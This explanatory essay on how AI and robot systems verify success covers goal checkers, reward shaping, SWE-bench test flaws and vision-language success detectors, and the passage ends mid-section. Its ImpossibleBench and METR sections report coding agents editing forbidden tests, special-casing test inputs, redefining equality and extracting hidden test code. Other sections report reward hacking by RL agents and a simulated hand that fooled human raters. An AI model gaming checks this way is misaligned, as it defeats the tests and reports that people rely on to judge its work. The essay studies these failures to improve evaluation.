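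According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training needs many scored attempts, so it works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a program can score an attempt in seconds and many attempts at once, and the scores contain little noise and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

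His main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. Some of this is a selection effect because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that is slow or noisy to score would struggle to become popular. The condition about noise raises a harder problem, because it requires the test result to closely follow the quality of the solution. Wei says, for example, that any layperson can quickly check that a website like Instagram is working. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Training against that check would produce sites that load photos but might not be secure, because security would not affect the score.

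### A test is only as independent as its inputs

Nav2 is an open-source navigation package for robots. It decides whether a robot has arrived by running a small program called a goal checker, and Nav2's *SimpleGoalChecker* is about as explicit as a test can be. If the goal is at position $(x_g, y_g)$ with heading $\theta_g$, the robot has arrived, under the default settings, when

$$\sqrt{(\hat x - x_g)^2 + (\hat y - y_g)^2} \le 0.25\ \text{m} \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat\theta - \theta_g| \le 0.25\ \text{rad},$$

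where 0.25 rad is about 14 degrees. The hats mark estimates. Localisation software works these out from sources such as wheel odometry and laser scans, and the checker reads them. One of the checker's other settings reflects this: it governs whether to check the position after the robot has turned to its final heading, in case the localisation has shifted slightly.

Suppose the goal is a loading bay 10 m along a corridor, and the localisation software has confused two similar doorways, so it places the robot 1 m further along than it is. The robot drives until its estimated position is 9.8 m. The checker calculates a remaining distance of 0.2 m and accepts it, but the robot is at 8.8 m, 1.2 m short of the bay. If the localisation error is $e$ and the tolerance is a smaller distance $t$, a robot that passes can be anywhere from $e - t$ to $e + t$ from the goal. With a tolerance of 0.25 m,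 that is 0.75 to 1.25 m here. If the tolerance were tightened to 1 cm, the robot would still stop about 1 m short. The same error would make the checker reject a robot standing exactly at the goal.

The designer fixed this test in advance and the robot cannot alter it, but it is not an independent check. The navigation software steers by the same position estimate that the test uses, so it keeps driving until that estimate matches the goal. If the estimate is a metre out, the test result will almost certainly be wrong too. An independent check needs a different input, such as a contact switch in the loading bay.

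A simulator removes this difficulty because it stores the robot's exact position, which a test can read. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, using the simulator's record of where the bricks were. In 1,000 attempts from random starting positions, the trained arm stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time, and no sensor error could have inflated that count. The team noted that a real robot might need extra instruments to locate the bricks. Moving such a test to a real robot therefore changes it, even if the code stays the same, because its inputs become estimates.

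### Rewards as tests in numerical form

A reward function is a success test that gives numbers instead of pass or fail. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use chess as an easy case. The designer assigns 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to all others. Keeping the queen earns nothing in itself, because it matters only as far as it helps to win. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts programmatic tests as proxy rewards, along with human ratings and AI-generated labels. It calls a reward misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective.

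*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into three kinds. A designer may weight the right considerations wrongly, for instance by giving commuting time too much weight relative to hard acceleration, which raises emissions. The designer may also substitute another quantity for the intended one, as with the ten-metre robot's wheel turns, or measure the right quantity over too small an area.

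If only the final result is rewarded, an arm that starts by moving at random has almost no successes to learn from. It will almost never stack one brick on another, so nearly every attempt scores 0. Popov and colleagues confirmed that their arm learned nothing useful this way. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards* for signs of progress. The arm received 0.125 at each time step for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 once the bricks were stacked. Further rewards rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its place. With all of these rewards, the arm learned the full task.

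Each shaping reward is a new proxy, and the team ran into several failures while designing theirs. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. At 0.25 per step, holding the brick for all 150 steps of an attempt earns 37.5, whereas stacking it halfway through earns 75 in the second half alone. Stacking earns more, but until the arm first succeeds at it, letting go only lowers its reward.

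In a third failure, the arm flipped the brick over because the team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. If that point was on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down would raise the point while the brick stayed on the table. The simulator supplied the exact position, so better sensing would not have helped.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without shaping rewards. They started some attempts partway through a successful run, with the arm already reaching for the brick or holding it. The arm then often came close to stacking, so it could learn from a reward for stacked bricks alone. This method changes where some attempts start but leaves the success test unchanged. But someone must supply the successful runs, either by demonstrating the task or by using a policy that can already do part of it.

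### When progress pays better than arrival

Shaping rewards draw a system towards situations that people consider useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small shaping reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. The paper distinguishes the *reward* of a state, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its *value*, which also includes the rewards likely to follow. In a game where a ladder leads to a key, the top rung has a high value but no reward. A designer who rewards the system for reaching the top rung has confused value with reward.

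Their example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. To reach the goal, which has a large reward $M$, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. At each step it can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A move from the intermediate state always reaches the goal, and the system always returns from the goal to the common state.

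Take $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A system that always tries to move on takes 102 steps on average to complete a round, 100 of them in the common state. It earns $100 - 1 = 99$ per round, or about 0.97 per step, the highest average possible. Suppose the designer treats the intermediate state as a sign of progress and gives it a proxy reward of 5 instead of −1. A full round then earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. Training on the proxy therefore favours staying there permanently, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible. In this example, the intermediate state's proxy reward only has to exceed 0.99, less than 1% of the reward at the goal, to have this effect.

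Marklund and colleagues define the confusion generally. A proxy $\hat r$ mixes reward and value to degree $\beta$, between 0 and 1, if it ranks policies in the same way as

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value under the best policy. They prove that, for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the best policy by the proxy earns −1 per step in their example once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. Two features of the example cause this. The system cannot return often to the state with the high reward, but it can remain as long as it likes in a state with high value and poor reward.

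Many one-off tasks have the first feature, because reaching the goal ends the task and the progress rewards stop. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent whose learned reward gave credit for anticipated success climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. Randløv and Alstrøm found in 1998 that an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination circled the destination indefinitely. The boat that kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing its race is another example. A designer can avoid some of these traps by subtracting as much reward for moving away as the system gets for moving closer, so that a full circle adds no reward. Marklund and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues with a general method from 1999 for adding shaping rewards without changing which policies are preferable.

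The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real settings. The game and bicycle examples suggest the pattern is more general, but nobody has shown how often it occurs outside such cases.

### Test suites as evidence

Coding agents avoid most of the trouble Nav2 has with its inputs, because a test can run a program and read its output exactly. Tests have become the main evidence that a coding agent has succeeded. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a description of a problem a user reported, along with the code as it stood at the time, and must write a *patch* (a change to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem, and tests that passed before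 and should still pass. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

A patch can pass these tests and still be wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of a project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to reveal differences in behaviour between each patch and the developers' own fix, and found differences for 29.6% of patches. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' reported success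 rates by about six percentage points.

One of their cases comes from the algebra library SymPy. A user had reported that, under a certain setting, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the faulty test for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch instead skipped that test whenever the setting was on, which removed the error but also let the library accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

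Tests can also reject correct work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description. One task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. Another task's tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

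That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model tended to fail. It amounts to at least about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. Selecting those tasks also made the audit better at finding tests that reject good patches than tests that accept bad ones. Wang and colleagues looked for tests that accept bad patches by examining the patches that passed. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

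OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The engineers judged inadequate tests, which could pass an incomplete fix, to be the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

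The best reported score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of all tasks, because the two shares add up to 107.7%. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. The model might also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

### Passing tests that no correct program can pass

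In the examples so far, the agents might simply have made mistakes that the tests missed. To measure how often agents exploit tests, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from existing coding tasks, altering the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 for a certain input has to return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a second one that expects a different answer. They told the agents to follow the description, so any pass means the agent broke the rules. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also ran the altered tests on the developers' fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded any task where either passed.

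OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the test input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed its answer accordingly. A few redefined equality so that every comparison with the expected answer was true.

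Instructions made a large difference to how often agents cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate had been above 85% even under a prompt that did not ask it to pass the tests, so conflicting instructions cannot fully explain the cheating. Giving agents a way to abandon a task and call for a person cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These rates come from 2025 agents on tasks that could not be passed honestly, so they do not estimate how often the same agents cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution is usually possible.

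A more recent evaluation shows how much such behaviour can distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to find its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallowed. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

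| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The tests recorded all these attempts as passes, so the score also depended on METR's ability to tell which passes were genuine. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

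### Hidden tests, final states and outside reviewers

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the performance, though agents could still cheat by writing code that recognised particular inputs.

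Tests can be hard to keep hidden, too. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put code that revealed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. SWE-bench hides its tests, but the developers' fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions from memory. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. Hiding the tests also makes a complete task description more important, since an agent that cannot see the tests has no fair way to learn about a requirement such as the name `get_annotation`.

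A test that checks the final state is harder to pass by altering the evidence. Advani's customer-service benchmark works this way, so an agent gains nothing by claiming a refund it never made. In their read-only experiment, Zhong and colleagues similarly restored the original test files before scoring. But such a test covers only the records the designer thought to include, and the final state may not show how it was reached. In another METR task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Submitting that answer would leave the same result as an honest solution. For a robot outside a simulator, the final state still has to be estimated.

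A designer can also ask someone else to judge the work. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to accept them, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. Some rejections were for style, so not all of them count as false successes, but others were for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally have.

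The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted. Their review is closer to the independent but crude check described earlier. It can catch errors that the tests miss, but it raises many false alarms and takes hours of expert time. Knight and Leveson also found that separate authorship does not guarantee independence.

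An outside tester may also depend on the organisation it tests. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

These remedies all assume that someone can state the goal precisely enough to test it. When that is hard, as with folding a shirt neatly, designers increasingly use a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, to judge whether the task has been done.

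## The machine-learning view: train a judge of success

Most people can tell at a glance whether a shirt is neatly folded, but a written test would have to specify where the sleeves lie, how straight the edges are and how many creases are too many, and a program would then have to measure all this from an image. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, point out that such goals are hard to test for two reasons. The system has to work out the state of the world from pixels, and it may be unclear which states count as success. Machine-learning researchers avoid writing the definition by collecting recordings that people have labelled as successes or failures and training a model to reproduce the labels.

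Such a model can also judge more than one task. Popov and colleagues had to write a test and several shaping rewards just for stacking two bricks. A success detector that takes the task as a sentence could judge stacking, folding or closing a drawer without new code. Robot researchers now use these verdicts to reward robots, filter training data, compare policies and decide when a robot should try again. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that they typically treat the verdicts as ground truth and seldom test the detector thoroughly first.

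### From a video to a yes or no

Du and colleagues called their method SuccessVQA, after visual question answering. The model receives a short clip and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and answers yes or no. To make training examples, human raters watched recordings and marked the frame in which the task was first complete. The team cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and kept eight frames from each. The correct answer was "yes" if the task was complete when the clip ended. If the robot had already undone its work by then, for instance by pulling out a gear it had inserted, the answer was "no".

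The team then *fine-tuned* Flamingo, an existing vision-language model, by continuing its training on these examples. They used more than 540,000 recordings for tasks in a simulated house.

The system must still combine its answers for separate clips into a verdict on the whole attempt. For robot arms, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last, so an attempt did not count if the part was already in place at the start. In the simulated house, where the goal could be a behaviour rather than a final state, they accepted a single "yes" for any clip. This second rule makes false passes more likely in longer recordings. If a detector wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of clips, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly pass 14% of failed attempts three clips long and 40% of those ten clips long.

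The fine-tuned model coped with unfamiliar wording, moved cameras and extra objects better than models designed specially for each setting. It had more trouble with videos of people doing everyday activities. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned a different model on recordings of two real robots. That model was robust to changes of wording but less so to changes in what the camera saw, and it transferred poorly between environments.

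### Scoring progress frame by frame

A learning system learns little from a verdict given only at the end of an attempt, as Popov and colleagues found when their robot arm almost never stacked a brick by chance. Newer detectors therefore also estimate how much of the task is complete at each frame. A model whose output is used as a reward is called a *reward model*. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot.

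Labelling progress is easy when the attempt succeeds. In a successful recording of $T$ frames, Liang and colleagues gave frame $t$ a progress of $t/T$, so the middle frame counts as half done. This is only roughly right, since a robot may spend half its time lining up with a drawer handle. The formula doesn't work for a failed attempt, because the robot may have got most of the way and then dropped everything. But a model trained only on successes would not learn to recognise failure.

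To make use of the failures, Liang and colleagues added a second kind of training, in which the model receives two recordings and one instruction and predicts which recording carries out the instruction better. Nobody has to decide how much progress a failed attempt made, only that a successful one was better. The team also paired recordings of different tasks and assigned zero progress throughout to the one that did not match the instruction. Other pairs contained a successful recording with a stretch played backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work.

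Training on comparisons made the model much better at ranking attempts. Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on 976 recordings from three universities, none of which were in the training data. They measured how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

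Another common measure, the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful recordings, hardly changed across the same three versions (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94). It could not have revealed the weakness, because a model that ignored the images and reported only elapsed time would score a perfect 1.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to supply the rewards while a real arm practised putting a bowl on a table. After about 45 minutes, the arm's success rate had risen from 20% to 85%. With an earlier reward model, RoboReward-4B, it reached 55%. RoboReward-4B often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so some of the gap between the two models (17 successes against 11) may be luck. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot detect contact forces or an unstable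 grip until the consequences become visible.

### Judging unfamiliar robots

Developers usually test a detector on recordings from the same source as its training data. To test detectors on data from other sources, Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, twelve of real robots and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures were unplanned, and people had staged or constructed most of the rest. Thirteen models classified each attempt as a success or failure.

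The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes that the model accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5 whatever the proportion of successes. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

Scores varied widely between collections. On one set of tabletop tasks the best model reached 0.95, but on fine assembly work, such as fitting parts into a board, none exceeded 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues think this is because models do well when they can judge the result by which object moved, but badly when it depends on whether two things are touching. They based this explanation on the examples they looked through, and had not labelled all the failures by type.

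In an image of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole. The team therefore had a model first draw a box around the relevant region and then judge only that region. This corrected 223 of Gemini's verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and raised its average from 0.773 to 0.797.

More surprisingly, five detectors built specially for this job did no better than the general models that their developers had started from:

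| Detector | After fine-tuning | Original general model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian nearly ties with the original model only because FailBench includes two collections from Guardian's own developers. Without those, Guardian scores 0.596 and the original model 0.639. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. When tested on 30 successes and 30 failures from FailBench, RoboFAC-7B rejected all the failures and 28 of the successes.

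The last detector in the table comes from *I-FailSense*. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) created its failure examples with little effort by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instructions. A recording of a robot lifting a red block becomes a failure if the instruction is to lift the blue one. The detector was right on about 91% of such cases in the simulator where it had trained. It also flagged 89% of 400 failed attempts in another simulator, but that test contained no successes, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On real recordings it was right on 74% after further training on real data, about the same as a general model with no such training. Every failure in its training showed a competent robot doing the wrong thing, which may help explain why it did no better than chance on FailBench's dropped objects and half-finished insertions.

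Fine-tuning can still work well when the judge assesses attempts like those it was trained on. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on successes and failures of the same policy it would later assess, using pairs of attempts that began from the same position. In simulated kitchen tasks, where the judge had to tell progress from failure by small visual differences, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3. With unfamiliar objects, it was right 91.4% of the time. When the judge chose among a real robot's possible next actions, successful stacking attempts rose from 23 to 32 out of 50.

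The two sets of results are compatible, because Sudhakar and colleagues tested their judge on the kind of robot and failure that it had trained on, and FailBench mostly did not. A published score is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a new robot. To find out, the user needs to check some of that robot's attempts by hand, including plenty of failures. Even with 100 hand-checked failures, the estimated share that the detector rejects has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

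### What a reported success is worth

A user mostly wants to know how often a reported success is real. This depends on the detector, but also on how often the robot succeeds. Let $p$ be the robot's true success rate, $a$ the share of successes that the detector accepts (its *sensitivity*) and $b$ the share of failures that it rejects (its *specificity*). Then the share of reported successes that are real is

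$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)}.$$

FailBench gives only the average of $a$ and $b$ for its best model. Suppose that both are 0.77, and that the robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. The detector accepts about 23 of the 30 successes and about 16 of the 70 failures. It therefore reports 39 successes, of which only 59% are real. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Robot's true success rate | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Reported successes that are real |
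|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 77% | 93% |
| 30% | 77% | 77% | 59% |
| 30% | 90% | 64% | 52% |
| 30% | 64% | 90% | 73% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| 5% | 77% | 77% | 15% |

The bottom row is the most problematic for training. A robot that is just starting to learn a task rarely succeeds, so about 85% of the rewards it received from this detector would be for failed attempts. The same detector would be quite useful for a robot that already succeeds often.

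The three middle rows with a 30% success rate and a balanced accuracy of 0.77 also show that it matters which way a detector errs. Several results suggest that general models tend to err towards reporting success. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,032 videos of simulated arms, half of which showed successful attempts. When the task was to pick something up, Gemini accepted 84% of the successful attempts, but 39% of the attempts it accepted were failures, which implies that it accepted about 54% of the failures. If the arm had succeeded in only 30% of attempts instead of half, just 40% of Gemini's reported successes would have been real.

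GPT-4.1 was stricter. When the arm had to put an object into a container, 98% of the successes GPT-4.1 reported were real, but it rejected about a quarter of the real successes. When the arm had to move one object near another, GPT-4.1 rejected three quarters of the real successes.

The false successes often looked plausible. Saurabh and colleagues found that the models accepted attempts in which the arm almost placed the object, or put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can. Navasardyan and colleagues found similar errors in the written reasoning of Gemma 4, the best openly available model in their test. After one failed stacking attempt, the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, an apple falls from the gripper on its way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but the reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside.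 Navasardyan and colleagues inspected a small share of the errors, with no fixed procedure, so these examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

A detector's confidence does little to identify its wrong verdicts. In the VISOR tests, Gemini assigned an average probability of about 99.99% or more to its own answers on every task. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error was never above 0.32 for either model. Longer reasoning isn't a reliable sign of a correct verdict either, since Gemma 4 wrote more on average when it was wrong. Taking a vote among several models helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes.

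### The same attempt in different words

The wording of an instruction can also mislead a detector that reads the task as text. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave models the same recording with different wordings of the same instruction. One task was to pick up a radish and then place it in a pink bowl. When the instruction was reworded to begin "After picking radish", the score moved from one end of a five-point scale to the other.

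The team tested 2,390 recordings of real robots with about nine wordings each. Three models had checked that the wordings meant the same thing, and two of them were also among the models tested. In a sample, the three checkers caught 24 of the 25 changes of meaning that people noticed. Scores of 1 or 2 counted as failure and scores of 4 or 5 as success. When the rewording described an end state instead of an action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 61% of recordings, GPT-5.1 on 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. These rates are high partly because a recording counted if even one of its nine or so wordings led to a contradiction. A single rewording reversed the original verdict 26% of the time for Flash-Lite and about 5% of the time for Sonnet.

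RoboReward-4B, a specialist model, gave contradictory judgments on only 9% of recordings and was more accurate than the general models. However, Jeung and colleagues built their test from a benchmark made by RoboReward's developers. On FailBench, the larger RoboReward-8B did worse than the general model it was built on.

Rewording the instruction is still an easy way to find errors, because it needs no ground truth. If a detector gives opposite verdicts on the same recording for two equivalent instructions, one verdict must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because a detector that ignored the instruction would also give matching verdicts.

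### The hand that only appeared to grasp

Consistent wording does not help if the recording itself is misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a system from human judgement. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the object.

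The people approved of what looked like a grasp, and the reward model learned that preference correctly. More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the error. The researchers dealt with it by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

A side camera would also have exposed the trick by showing the gap between the hand and the object. But an extra view helps only if the judge uses it. In one FailBench recording, the gripper never closes on a bunch of grapes. From one camera, the grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers, while two others show them lying on the table. Gemma 4 received all three views and still answered that the robot had succeeded.

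A program could guard against this by judging each view separately and accepting the attempt only if every view shows success. That would reject more genuine successes, because the arm often blocks one of the cameras. A second view also doesn't always improve a trained detector. In tests by Grislain and colleagues, adding a camera on the gripper raised accuracy on real recordings from 71% to 74% but lowered it in simulation from 91% to 88%.

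### Joints, touch and a gentle tug

Robots also have sensors that do not depend on a camera angle. An arm measures the positions and speeds of its own joints, and these change when it carries a load. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) examined how many false successes these measurements can reveal.

Bedi simulated a two-armed robot that either passed a cube from one hand to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. The robot judged its success by a simple test on its joint data. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that had passed this test, but 48% of the cube transfers and 32% of the insertions had in fact failed, according to the simulator's record.

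One detector then re-examined these attempts using 39 statistics about joint speeds. Another used only three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position, and apparent size.

| Task | False successes caught from joint data | False successes caught from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

A failed transfer changes the weight on the arm, which alters how the joints move. A misplaced peg affects the joint data less. After the joint-data check, about 83% of the remaining insertions would be real, up from 68%. After the image check, about 97% would be real.

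Bedi warns that the joint figures are upper limits. In part of the cube task, the average readings for real and false successes differed by about one part in a thousand, and noise in a real sensor would probably hide a difference that small. The insertion figure is also inflated because the program that controlled the arms had access to the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the movements carried information about the peg that an ordinary robot would lack.

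The camera did far better here than the large models did on FailBench's assembly tasks, but the task was easier. The camera viewed one coloured object from a known position in a simulator, and the failed pegs had ended up away from the socket. A peg in the right place but not fully inserted would look almost the same on camera as a fully inserted one.

Bedi added force readings, which seem a natural answer to that problem, but found no measurable improvement over joint data in these two tasks. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested the models on images alone, so their results don't show how much touch would help with assembly.

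The robot can also test the result physically. It can pull gently on the peg, or raise the gripper and check whether the grapes come with it. Sutton's robot similarly tests a chair by sitting on it. A physical test would have immediately shown that the simulated hand wasn't holding the object, because the object wouldn't have moved with it. The test has to suit the goal, though. A peg may resist a tug because it has jammed halfway, and a hard tug can pull out a correctly inserted one. Repeatedly lifting a folded shirt to check it will spoil the fold.

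### Watching the assumptions instead of the result

Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and colleagues at Brigham Young University have proposed *assumption-alignment tracking*, in which a robot monitors whether the assumptions behind its decisions still hold instead of judging the result. The designer lists the decision-making program's assumptions about the robot's surroundings and hardware, and writes a small checker for each one. While the robot works, the checkers score how well the assumptions match what it observes. The robot then predicts how well the present attempt will go by comparing these scores with those from earlier attempts with known outcomes.

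The ten-metre robot, for example, assumes that its wheels grip, that its motors respond to commands and that the floor ahead is clear. On ice, its accelerometers would register no forward acceleration when the wheels began to turn. The score for grip would fall, and the robot could lower its estimate of success long before it had counted twenty turns. The low score would also identify which assumption had failed, so the robot could try another route instead of repeating the first. A success detector that assessed the finished drive could report only that the robot was in the wrong place.

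The method depends on the designer's list of assumptions. If nobody wrote down that the brick must stay in the gripper, no score will fall when the brick drops out. The checkers also need sensors, which can themselves be wrong. The robot can learn from earlier attempts only if something else established how they ended. A broken assumption does not prove failure, since a robot that slips for a moment may still reach its destination.

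Even so, assumption tracking and a camera-based judge should often fail in different circumstances. A hand that blocks the camera does not affect a checker that reads the gripper's force sensor, and a camera can show a brick on the floor even if no one listed that risk.

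## The agent-design view: make the goal about the world, not the signal

Extra evidence helps a system only if its goal gives it a reason to use that evidence. Suppose the robot that must travel ten metres has a camera that could show it standing still on the ice. If its goal is to make the wheel count reach twenty, the picture makes no difference, because the count reaches twenty either way. If its goal is to end up ten metres further on, the picture shows that it has not finished. Theorists of agent design conclude that the fault lies mainly in the system's goal, and only secondarily in its sensors.

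They mostly study idealised agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected value under a *utility function*, a formula that assigns values to outcomes. Saying that such an agent "prefers" a false reading means only that the formula gives a higher value to the actions that produce one.

### The apricot on the plate

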